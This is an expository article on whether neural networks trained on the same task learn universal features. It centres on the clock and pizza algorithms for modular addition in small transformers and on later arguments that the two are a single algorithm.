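# Different algorithms in equally accurate neural networks, and what they show about universal features

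## Universal features, natural kinds and the argument from divergence

The universality hypothesis is the claim that neural networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features (internal quantities) and circuits (the machinery that computes with them). It is a working assumption of much research in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that explains a network's behaviour by working out what happens inside it. The hypothesis often comes with the more ambitious idea that features found in many networks are discoveries about the world, much as the chemical elements are. Several experiments appear to count against both ideas, because the networks in them seem to solve their task in different ways despite having the same training data and accuracy.

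### Seeds, features, circuits and logits

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training starts with random weights. The training program gives the network examples in random order, measures how wrong its answers are and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. A single number, the seed, determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two networks trained with different seeds end up with different weights, even if the data and the architecture (the arrangement of layers) are the same.

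Some of that difference comes only from the order of the neurons within a layer, which is arbitrary. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) points out that shuffling the neurons and rearranging the connecting weights to match produces a network that computes exactly the same function. Comparing weights one by one therefore shows very little, so researchers compare networks through larger units.

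For each input, a neuron produces a number, its activation. A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate quantity, that the network represents in its activations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. These neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. A feature may also correspond to a weighted combination of many neurons, and one neuron may serve several features. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that researchers also use the word "feature" for the internal component that represents the property. Anyone comparing networks has to distinguish the two meanings, because two networks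 can represent the same property with different internal components.

A circuit is a group of neurons and connecting weights that carries out an identifiable step of the computation. Each curve detector in InceptionV1 has strong positive weights from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer, at positions along the curve, and negative weights from detectors of opposing orientation. It therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up. Olah and colleagues tested this account by setting all the weights by hand to match it, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

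The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit. A network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113 has 113 logits. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so two networks can have identical accuracy on a set of inputs even if their logits, and the computations that produce them, differ a good deal.

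### The universality hypothesis and its two strengths

Li and colleagues raised universality as an open question, under the name "convergent learning". They trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each from a different random start. On validation images not used in training, the four networks scored between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. They then recorded every neuron's activations on those images and, for each neuron in one network, found the neuron in another whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. This suggests that the networks shared a core of features, but that some features in one network had no close match in any single neuron of another.

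Matches often got worse when each neuron had to have its own partner. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six neurons to represent the variety of human faces where another uses five, leaving the sixth without a partner even though both networks represent the same variety. This guess fits their broader finding that small groups of neurons in different networks tended to span the same range of activation patterns, while the individual neurons in those groups did not correspond. Whether the networks had learned the same thing therefore depended on whether one compared individual neurons or groups.

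Five years later Olah and colleagues claimed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four families of image network. They had also seen low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal. Stronger evidence would have to show that the same feature recurs, and not just a correlated one, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same pictures. It would also have to show that the same pattern of weights joins the recurring features in each network. Correlations like those Li and colleagues measured cannot meet that standard by themselves.

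*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same specific features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that networks share underlying principles, or a common family of circuits, but it is partly arbitrary which members of the family a given network learns. If only the weak version is true, a researcher who has analysed one network knows what the next might contain, but not what it does contain, as they would under the strong version. Chughtai and colleagues tested both versions on small networks that learn group composition, a family of mathematical tasks that includes modular addition, and their results favoured the weak one.

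The labels "weak" and "strong" are not standard. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "weak" for networks that share algorithms but encode them differently, and "strong" for networks whose internal representations converge. They find more support for the weak claim in this sense too, and note that recent work has found the similarity measurements behind the strong claim to be fragile. Two networks might meet this definition of "strong" by encoding their features in the same way, yet learn different members of the family, which would refute strong universality as Chughtai and colleagues define it. Most of the argument over small mathematical networks concerns this last definition.

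### Why a recurring feature looks like a natural kind

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a kind is natural when the grouping follows divisions that exist in the world, and not merely the purposes of the people classifying. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts gold with "footwear under $100". All gold has the same atomic structure, so a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample knows it for the next. Cheap shoes have little in common beyond their price. Some groupings only look natural. "Jade", for example, covers two distinct minerals, so what is true of one piece may not be true of another. Philosophers disagree about what else makes a kind natural, but most require that it support inferences from some members to others.

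Something manufactured can still belong to a natural kind. Vitamin C made in a factory, for example, belongs to the same kind as vitamin C from an orange. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the question as open only when every instance of a kind is artificial. That case may not cover some features of image networks, such as curve detectors, which neuroscientists believe also exist in animal brains.

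The argument for treating a recurring feature as a natural kind is roughly that its recurrence reflects structure in the world. A curve detector found in one network could be an accident of its seed. If the same detector appears in networks with different seeds, architectures and training photographs, a better explanation is what the networks share, which is their task and a world with many curved edges. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that training data inherits structure from the world, and that a network succeeds on new inputs to the extent that it has learned that structure. They compare features to subatomic particles, unseen things that scientists posit to explain what they can see. Recurrence also makes a feature useful in the way natural kinds are, since finding it in some networks gives grounds for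 expecting it in others.

This reasoning is only suggestive. The networks that Olah and colleagues compared had more in common than the world they depicted. They all scanned images with small repeated filters, and they all learned from photographs that people had chosen to take. A feature might recur because this use of filters makes it easy to learn. Even an overlap between the concepts of networks and humans would not establish that those concepts are natural kinds. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) offers a more deflationary reading, on which the overlap would suggest that people also form concepts to solve hard prediction problems, rather than having an innate talent for finding natural kinds.

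### The argument from divergence

Although recurrence does not prove that a feature is a natural kind, failure to recur might still prove that it is not one. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) states the underlying expectation that if networks discover real patterns, their representations should converge across architectures. This is the first premise of the argument from divergence, and the second is that in some cases representations do not converge.

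1. If a feature is a natural kind, networks that solve the same task equally well should all have it.
2. Some networks that solve the same task equally well use different features or different algorithms.
3. So the features on which those networks differ are not natural kinds.

The best-known support for premise 2 is a 2023 report by Zhong and colleagues that networks trained on the same modular addition data add by different procedures, nicknamed the clock and the pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that this was alarming because, if small networks with a single task can learn circuits that have nothing in common, a large language model may contain many unrelated circuits for one task, and finding them all could be hopeless.

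The first premise needs the phrase "equally well" because a network that fails at a task may lack a feature only because it never learned the task. The conclusion covers only the features on which the networks differ, so a divergence in modular addition has no bearing on curve detectors. If two networks have the same features but combine them differently, the argument counts against the universality of their circuits, not their features. Premise 1 can be read as a strict rule or a tendency. A single pair of divergent networks refutes a strict rule, but refuting a tendency requires counting how often networks diverge across many seeds.

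There are three places to resist.

**The networks may not really differ.** Two networks can have different weights without differing in substance. The trivial case is when they have the same neurons in a different order, but there are subtler ones. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares small language models trained from different seeds and finds that their feature directions disagree at first but match after a rotation of the activation space. *On the geometry and topology of representations* similarly finds that supposedly unrelated circuits for modular addition have equivalent geometry. But with enough freedom to transform one network into another, any two networks that give the same answers will count as the same, and universality becomes true by definition. Anyone who makes this reply therefore has to say which transformations are allowed, and why.

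**The networks may not perform equally.** Accuracy is always measured on a particular set of inputs. The four networks of Li and colleagues lie within a fifth of a percentage point of one another on the ImageNet validation images, but they may make mistakes on different images and may perform differently on other inputs, such as pencil drawings. If networks that differ internally also differ in what they can do outside the test set, premise 1 survives, because the network without the feature has not solved the same task as well. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for such differences in edge cases and patterns of breakdown, which can indicate which algorithm a network uses. The objection has much more force for language and images than for arithmetic. Adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113 has only 12,769 possible questions, so a researcher can check every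 one.

**Kinds may not require a single solution.** Chughtai and colleagues suggest that a "periodic table" of universal features may exist even if strong universality fails, with each network containing a selection. A network without a given feature would not count against the table, just as a rock without gold is no evidence that gold is not an element. Training would then have several attractors, types of solution that it reaches from many different starting points, and each might be as real as the others. This reply denies premise 1. It is weak if the table can be extended to fit each new network, because such a table predicts nothing. Group composition is a favourable case because the mathematics of each group fixes a finite list of candidates in advance. Nobody has such a list for photographs or English prose.

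### Whether one network tells us about others

Olah and colleagues used a comparison with biology to explain why universality matters in practice. If every species had cells with completely different parts, there would be little point in studying cells in general, and biologists would concentrate on a few species that mattered to them. Researchers can catalogue features once and recognise them in each new model if strong universality holds, but if universality mostly fails, they will have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Chughtai and colleagues concluded from their results that taking a single network apart is not enough to understand others. They argued that if universality is false, the field should move from small models towards automated methods that work directly on the large models people use. Barez and colleagues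 raise the same concern about AI safety, cautioning that even a complete account of one model might not apply to another.

A finding about one model may hold for another in some respects but not in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five respects in which components of two models might correspond: what they do, where they sit, when in training they appear, how they connect to other components, and which region of the space of possible weights they occupy. Trott then examined attention heads, the components that move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and focused on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The models were nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Strong attention to the preceding token emerged after about a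 thousand training steps in almost all the models, and one curve fitted to all of them accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its strength over training. The location of the heads varied considerably more than their timing. A researcher who had studied only one of these models could therefore have predicted with some confidence when such heads would appear in the others, but would have had much less confidence in predicting their location.

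## Modular addition by clock and by pizza

Comparisons between language models usually cover only a few components, because nobody can yet describe everything they compute. But networks that do modular addition are small enough for researchers to work out the whole procedure. Modular addition means adding two whole numbers, a and b, and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock face p is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2.

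*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) reports networks that solve this task by adding angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) calls that procedure the clock. It also reports networks that use a different procedure, which it calls the pizza: they average two points and double the angle of the result. In the second paper's experiments, both kinds of network answered every held-out question correctly.

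### Numbers on a circle

Both groups trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A one-layer transformer first converts each of its two inputs into an embedding, a learned list of numbers. Attention then mixes the two embeddings, weighting each by an amount that the network normally computes afresh for each pair of inputs. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in this mixture and applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. A final set of weights turns the neurons' activations into p logits, one for each possible remainder.

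The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no sign that 3 comes after 2 or that the numbers wrap around. After training, however, the embeddings often contain circles. Two of the quantities in the embedding of a are close to

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p.

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers 0 to p−1 wind around the circle. With p = 12 and k = 1, the numbers sit in their usual order, 30 degrees apart. With k = 5, consecutive numbers are 150 degrees apart. An embedding can hold several circles with different frequencies, and trained networks generally use more than one.

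### Adding angles: the clock

On a circle of frequency k, the answer to a + b sits at the angle w(a+b). The network has only the coordinates of a and b, and adding coordinates does not add angles. Multiplying them in the right combinations does, by two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

To score a candidate answer c, the network multiplies these two results by cos(wc) and sin(wc) and adds the products. This gives the logit

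cos(w(a+b−c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

For 8 + 6 with p = 12 and k = 1, 8 sits at 240 degrees, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 sits at 180 degrees, with coordinates (−1, 0). The identities give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees, where 2 sits. The logit for 2 is therefore 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, directly opposite 2 on the circle, gets −1.

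A layer of ReLU neurons cannot directly multiply two inputs, but attention can. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, the attention weight on a was close to one half plus a small multiple of the difference between a wave in a and the same wave in b. Two of the four attention heads multiplied this weight by the embeddings, which were also waves in a and b, to obtain products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). The other two heads only made the embeddings larger.

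That network learned addition modulo p = 113 from 30 per cent of the possible pairs, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. It used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five corresponding cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in its logits. Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the logits, because a good fit does not prove that a network computes its answers in this way. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the errors much larger. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70 per cent, so the parts that the clock leaves out were mostly noise.

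A clock needs several circles because one circle barely separates the correct remainder from some wrong ones. On the circle of frequency 14, a candidate eight places away from the correct remainder scores 0.998, while the correct remainder scores 1. On the circle of frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990. Adding the scores from all five circles gives the correct remainder a clearly higher total than any other candidate.

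Four more networks, with the same design but different seeds, also used the clock. Each had its own set of three or four frequencies; one used 2, 9, 19 and 31. These five networks already fit weak universality better than strong, because they use the same algorithm with different frequencies.

The clock algorithm can also be used for modular multiplication. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that places numbers on circles according to these exponents and approximately multiplies by using the clock to add them.

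### Averaging points: the pizza

Zhong and colleagues asked what happens when attention cannot multiply. They fixed the attention weights at a constant value, so that the network simply adds the two embeddings. Up to a factor of two, this is the same as finding the midpoint between a and b. The midpoint has the coordinates

cos(w(a−b)/2) × ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) ).

The bracketed term is a point on the circle at half the angle of the correct answer. The factor in front depends only on the difference between a and b. It pulls the midpoint towards the centre and, when negative, also moves it to the opposite side.

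For 8 and 6 the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies at 210 degrees and 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210 degrees gives 420, which is 60 degrees after a full turn, the position of 2. Doubling also gives the same answer for midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. The numbers 11 and 3 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies at 30 degrees, directly opposite the first, but doubling 30 degrees gives 60 as well.

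All pairs with the same answer therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The points closer to that line than to any other answer's line form two opposite wedges, the slices that give the pizza algorithm its name. The network has to determine which pair of wedges contains the midpoint.

Absolute values are enough to double an angle approximately, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

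The two sides agree exactly at every multiple of 45 degrees and never differ by more than about 0.17. For the midpoint of 8 and 6, the left side is 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. The same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees approximates the sine and gives 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) lies at about 63 degrees, so the nearest answer is still 2. ReLU neurons produce absolute values easily, since one neuron can output the positive part of a quantity and another can output the negative part with its sign reversed.

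The final step is the same as in the clock, and the logit comes out as

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the clock's logit multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre.

Trained networks use many more neurons for the doubling than this minimal version needs. In one network that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 44 neurons served a single circle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained what such a group of neurons does in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, and its output points at twice that angle. Adding up the neurons' outputs approximates an integral, just as adding up thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. The exact integral is two thirds of cos(w(a+b−c)). In the network they examined most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent.

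### Opposite pairs

A single pizza fails when a and b sit opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The pairs add up to 8 and 10, but the two sums can't be distinguished using the midpoint alone. Its distance from the centre is zero, and so are all twelve logits.

Nearly opposite pairs have the same problem to a lesser degree. The four pairs below each add up to 2 on a clock face. For each pair, the clock algorithm gives the correct answer a logit of 1, 0.13 more than the next best answer.

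| Pair | Difference | Pizza: logit for 2 | Pizza: lead over next best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 8 and 6 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 9 and 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 10 and 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues used p = 59. Because p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close enough to shrink the logits to under 3 per cent of their full size.

Several circles solve the problem because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. The main pizza network in the study had circles of frequency 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the circle of frequency 17, where the formula gives the correct answer a logit of only 0.03. For the same pair, the correct answer gets 0.53 on the circle of frequency 3 and 0.34 on the circle of frequency 44, and the network adds the three logits. With only one circle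 left in its embeddings, the network answered 32.8 per cent of questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. Zhong and colleagues report the accuracy with all three circles as 91.4 per cent in one place and 99.7 per cent in another.

The embeddings also contained three further circles, each with twice the frequency of one of the main three. Doubling the frequency brings opposite numbers together. On a clock face with k = 2, both 10 and 4 sit at 240 degrees, so their midpoint is on the circle, as far from the centre as possible. The network then reverses the sign to reach 60 degrees, where the correct answer, 2, belongs. Zhong and colleagues called these extra circles "accompanying pizzas" and found that they mattered little by the end of training, since alone they gave only 16.7 per cent accuracy. They conjectured that the accompanying circles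 form early to handle opposite pairs and are then pruned by weight decay, which keeps shrinking weights towards zero during training.

### Telling a pizza from a clock

The evidence comes mainly from two networks with p = 59. Model A has constant attention and Model B has ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues concluded that Model A uses the pizza algorithm and Model B uses the clock algorithm, although one sentence of their paper mistakenly swaps them.

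The first measure, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to the two input embeddings. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to that embedding would raise the logit fastest. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect, and the two gradients are equal. In the clock algorithm, the gradient for each embedding depends on the position of the other. The measure is 100 per cent when the two gradients always point the same way. Model A scored 99.37 per cent and Model B 33.36 per cent. By the clock formula, the similarity for one circle is cos(w(a−b)), which averages zero over all pairs. Model B therefore clearly does not use the pizza algorithm, but its gradients are more symmetrical than those of an ideal clock.

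The other measure, distance irrelevance, shows how little the logit for the correct answer depends on the difference a−b. It is the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. It is close to 0 for a pizza, where the difference largely determines the logit, and close to 1 for a clock, where the difference is irrelevant. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85.

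Zhong and colleagues also reduced Model A's embeddings to one circle at a time and compared all its logits with the clock and pizza formulas. On each circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Because the formulas differ in only one factor, the clock formula would account for about 80 per cent of the variance even in a model that used the pizza algorithm perfectly. Both figures are therefore about what one would expect if Model A used the pizza algorithm.

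The measures are less decisive for networks in between. Zhong and colleagues say pizzas typically score below 0.4 on distance irrelevance and clocks above it, but they set the boundary at 0.6 when they classify networks in bulk. They also estimated gradient symmetricity from only 100 random combinations of a, b and c. *On the geometry and topology of representations* repeated both measurements on 703 networks of each design, using every combination. The scores of networks with constant and with ordinary attention overlapped a good deal, and neither measure always separated them. Some overlap would arise even if the measures were perfect, because a network with ordinary attention can still learn a pizza. But the paper goes further and concludes that the two designs run the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja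 and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion.

### The boundary between the two

To find out what leads a network to one procedure or the other, Zhong and colleagues built a range of designs between Model A and Model B that differ in a number called the attention rate. At a rate of 1, the network uses its own attention weights, at 0 it uses constant ones, and in between it uses a weighted average of the two. They trained one-layer networks at random attention rates and kept those that were correct on every pair in the held-out fifth of the 3,481 possible pairs.

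At low attention rates nearly all the networks with circular embeddings were pizzas, and at high rates nearly all were clocks. The changeover was fairly sharp and came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Width here is the number of values in each embedding, which ranged from 32 to 512. The boundary was close to a straight line on a plot of attention rate against width. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention, because an attention weight remains a single number however long the embeddings are. If they are right, a wide enough network should learn a pizza even with ordinary attention. To check, they trained networks of width 1,024 and, after several tries, obtained one with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 per cent and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

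Some networks near the boundary had intermediate scores. Zhong and colleagues think these may be hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas, but they did not reverse-engineer one to confirm it. A network can also shift from one pattern to the other during training. In a network with full attention, the correct logits depended on a−b in a pizza-like way early in training, but this dependence gradually faded.

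Zhong and colleagues state in their abstract that small changes to hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as width) and to initial weights can lead to different algorithms, but their systematic evidence concerns the hyperparameters. The seed could well determine which algorithm a network learns when its hyperparameters are close to the boundary between the two. The several tries at width 1,024 are some evidence of this, although the failed tries may just have produced networks without circular embeddings.

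Away from the boundary, changing only the seed seems to change little. All five of Nanda and colleagues' networks were clocks. Most of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained with constant attention and different seeds doubled angles in the same way. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained a network without attention under nine optimisers, the rules that turn errors into weight changes. With three seeds for each optimiser, the average distance irrelevance stayed between 0.980 and 0.986, far from a pizza's value. That network receives its two inputs side by side instead of added together. Zhong and colleagues had already found that this change alone greatly raises distance irrelevance in networks without attention.

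The contrast between clock and pizza is mainly one between architectures. Strong universality, as Chughtai and colleagues define it, concerns networks trained in similar ways, and a network whose attention cannot multiply is arguably not similar enough to count. The contrast counts more against the bolder claim of Olah and colleagues that the same circuits recur across different models. Even against that claim, it bears more on circuits than on features, because clocks and pizzas both represent their inputs as points on circles and both end up with the cosine and sine of w(a+b). They differ in how they compute those values from the points.

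### Solutions without circles

Most of the networks in the study did not meet its criteria for either a clock or a pizza. Zhong and colleagues scored each network on how closely the four main directions of variation in its embeddings matched pure waves, and counted it as circular if it scored at least 99.5 per cent. Among the one-layer transformers that answered all the held-out pairs correctly, only 34.31 per cent met this threshold. With two, three and four layers, the figures were 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 per cent.

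In some of the other networks, the numbers lay along a line or on a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to future work, so the study does not show how many further algorithms they contain. There may be fewer than the percentages suggest, because a network with slightly distorted circles would fail the strict threshold while still running a recognisable clock or pizza. Even so, the division into two algorithms describes only the minority of successful networks that passed the threshold.

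### Equal accuracy and unequal confidence

Model A and Model B both reach 100 per cent accuracy, but the correct answer leads by different margins in the two models. For each circle of a pizza, this lead shrinks as a and b approach opposite positions. A disturbance of the logits that would not change a clock's answer could then make a pizza's answer wrong. Zhong and colleagues saw this effect when they removed all but one circle from the embeddings. Model A failed at particular differences between a and b, whereas Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

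The argument from divergence requires two networks that perform equally well. These two are equally accurate on the held-out pairs, but they differ in how far the right answer scores above the wrong ones, so they count as equal only if performance excludes that margin.

The size of the difference in confidence also depends on training. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete logits of a network with constant attention, the supposed pizza design. The clock formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variance and the pizza formula for 86 per cent. The clock formula fitted better because of the circles of doubled frequency, which contribute most where the main circles contribute least. In the clock-face example, adding a doubled circle at half strength changes the correct logits for the four pairs in the table from 1, 0.87, 0.50 and 0 to 0.50, 0.62, 0.75 and 0.50. This removes most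 of the dependence on distance, even though the neurons still work on midpoints. Model A had lost most of the benefit of its doubled circles by the end of training. Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2, while Yip and colleagues used 0.01, so stronger pruning may be why Model A's outputs still looked like those of a pizza.

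## Whether clock and pizza are one algorithm

A network that averages points can still produce logits close to a clock's, so logits alone are not enough to identify the procedure a network uses. Two 2025 papers, written by largely the same researchers, instead examine the neurons' inputs. Both deny that clock and pizza are different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits may differ a great deal, but argue that they follow a single, more abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* argues that the circuits themselves are the same, because supposed clocks also average points. Zhong and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

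### Neurons that add two waves

Both papers start from what McCracken and colleagues call a simple neuron. Before ReLU, such a neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, both with the same frequency:

cos(w(a−s)) + cos(w(b−t)).

As before, w = 2πk/p. The numbers s and t are the neuron's phases, the values of a and b to which it responds most strongly. The neuron changes the logit of each candidate c in proportion to cos(w(c−s−t)), so it raises the logit of s + t the most. On a clock face with k = 1, a neuron with both phases at 7 raises the logit of 2 the most, since 7 + 7 = 2. It also responds strongly to the pair 8 and 6, because each is one place from 7, and their sum is also 2.

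Neurons with different frequencies look different when plotted. McCracken and colleagues remove this difference by renumbering the inputs, which they call remapping. Suppose p = 59 and the frequency is 17. Adding 1 to a number moves it 17/59 of the way around the circle, but adding 7 moves it two full turns and 1/59 of another. The numbers 0, 7, 14 and 21 therefore sit next to each other in that order on the circle. Listing all the numbers in this order turns the wave of frequency 17 into a wave of frequency 1. After remapping, sample neurons from Model A (the published pizza), Model B (the published clock) and a network without attention looked alike.

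To see how widely this holds, McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks for each combination of three designs and four widths. A single wave in each input fitted most first-layer neurons well, and the fit improved as the networks got wider. They then trained ten networks from different seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, and replaced the neurons with their fitted waves. They counted a success only if all ten networks kept their perfect accuracy, which happened over a wide range of settings. This result conflicts with part of the original account of the clock, in which Nanda and colleagues modelled the neurons as responding to products of waves in a and b.

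Neurons do not have to use cosines to solve the task. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built partly or wholly from square waves, which jump between two values, also reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows. The prevalence of simple neurons is therefore an empirical finding about training.

### Exact and approximate remainders

McCracken and colleagues name their abstract algorithm after the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, if the modulus is a product of whole numbers that share no factors, one can add modulo each number separately and then combine the results.

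When p = 91, which is 7 × 13, the sum 50 + 51 can be worked out from remainders. Divided by 7, the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2, so the answer must leave 3. Divided by 13, they leave 11 and 12, which add up to 23, so the answer must leave 10. Between 0 and 90, the numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those that leave 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, which matches 101 − 91 = 10.

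Each list is a coset, which in modular addition is a set formed by adding one fixed number to every member of a subgroup. The subgroups here are the multiples of 7 and the multiples of 13. A neuron with a suitable frequency can pick out a coset. With p = 91, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every seven numbers, so it has the same value at 3, 10, 17 and the rest of the first list.

When p is prime, as 59 and 113 are, this cannot work exactly, because a prime has no factors other than 1 and itself. But a wave still favours numbers close to its peak. Model A has circles of frequency 17, 3 and 44. If the correct answer is 10, its nearest neighbours on the three circles are as follows.

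| Frequency | One place from 10 | Two places from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3, 17 | 24, 55 |
| 3 | 30, 49 | 29, 50 |
| 44 | 6, 14 | 2, 18 |

McCracken and colleagues call each row, together with 10 itself, an approximate coset. Its members are neighbours on the circle but need not share a remainder. Only 10 belongs to all three. Adding the clock formula's scores from each circle gives 10 a total of 3 and every other candidate at most 1.94.

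The "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem" generalizes this procedure. The network uses several frequencies, and its neurons pick out an approximate coset around the answer on each circle. The logits add up so that the candidate common to all the cosets gets the highest total. McCracken and colleagues found the expected pattern in Model A, where neurons on the third circle that responded strongly to one number also responded strongly to the numbers four places above and below it.

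They compare the procedure to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections one step at a time. Two programs can use it even if they store their data differently. On this view, clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out the same procedure.

### Discs and tori

The stronger claim, that the circuits are the same, depends on a theorem in *On the geometry and topology of representations* about groups of simple neurons with one frequency. If a neuron has the same phase for both inputs, a standard identity splits what it receives into two parts:

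cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

Each neuron has its own phase φ, now written as an angle, but the two brackets depend only on the inputs, so every neuron in the group uses the same two quantities. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint between a and b. Over all pairs of inputs, these points fill a disc, the shape on which the pizza algorithm works.

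If a neuron's two phases are independent, the brackets no longer combine. The group then needs four quantities: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. They specify one point on a circle for a and another for b. All such pairs of points together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

The disc is a projection of the torus. Adding the two cosines gives one coordinate of the disc, and adding the two sines gives the other. This projection loses information. On a clock face, for example, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are different points on the torus, but both map to the centre of the disc.

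Under the theorem, any group without perfectly matched phases is a torus, but in trained networks the difference between a disc and a torus is a matter of degree. If a neuron's two phases differ by an angle 2δ, a share sin²δ of the variance in its input lies outside the disc. This share is zero when the phases match and averages one half when they are independent. When they nearly match, it is close to zero and the torus is almost flat.

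### From a point to an answer

The neurons still have to turn a point on the disc or torus into logits, and the earlier accounts did not fully explain how. Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both checked what the ReLU layer did by running every pair of inputs through it.

The integral that Yip and colleagues found supplies the missing mechanism for networks with constant attention. In the network they studied most closely, the neurons' phases were spaced roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum of the outputs approximates an integral over all phases φ from −π to π, with each output phase twice the input phase:

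∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)).

Yip and colleagues calculated from the weights, without running all the inputs, that the error could not exceed 48 to 70 per cent of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The true error was less than a tenth of that limit, so their account does not fully explain why the approximation is so good. The account also fits some seeds better than others. In 100 of their 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. In those 100, the error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the circles.

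They also split ReLU into two halves, x/2 and |x|/2. The pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits produced by the |x|/2 half alone. The x/2 half, together with the doubled frequencies, brought the total logits closer to the clock formula. The same network therefore looks like a pizza or a clock depending on whether one examines part of its output or all of it.

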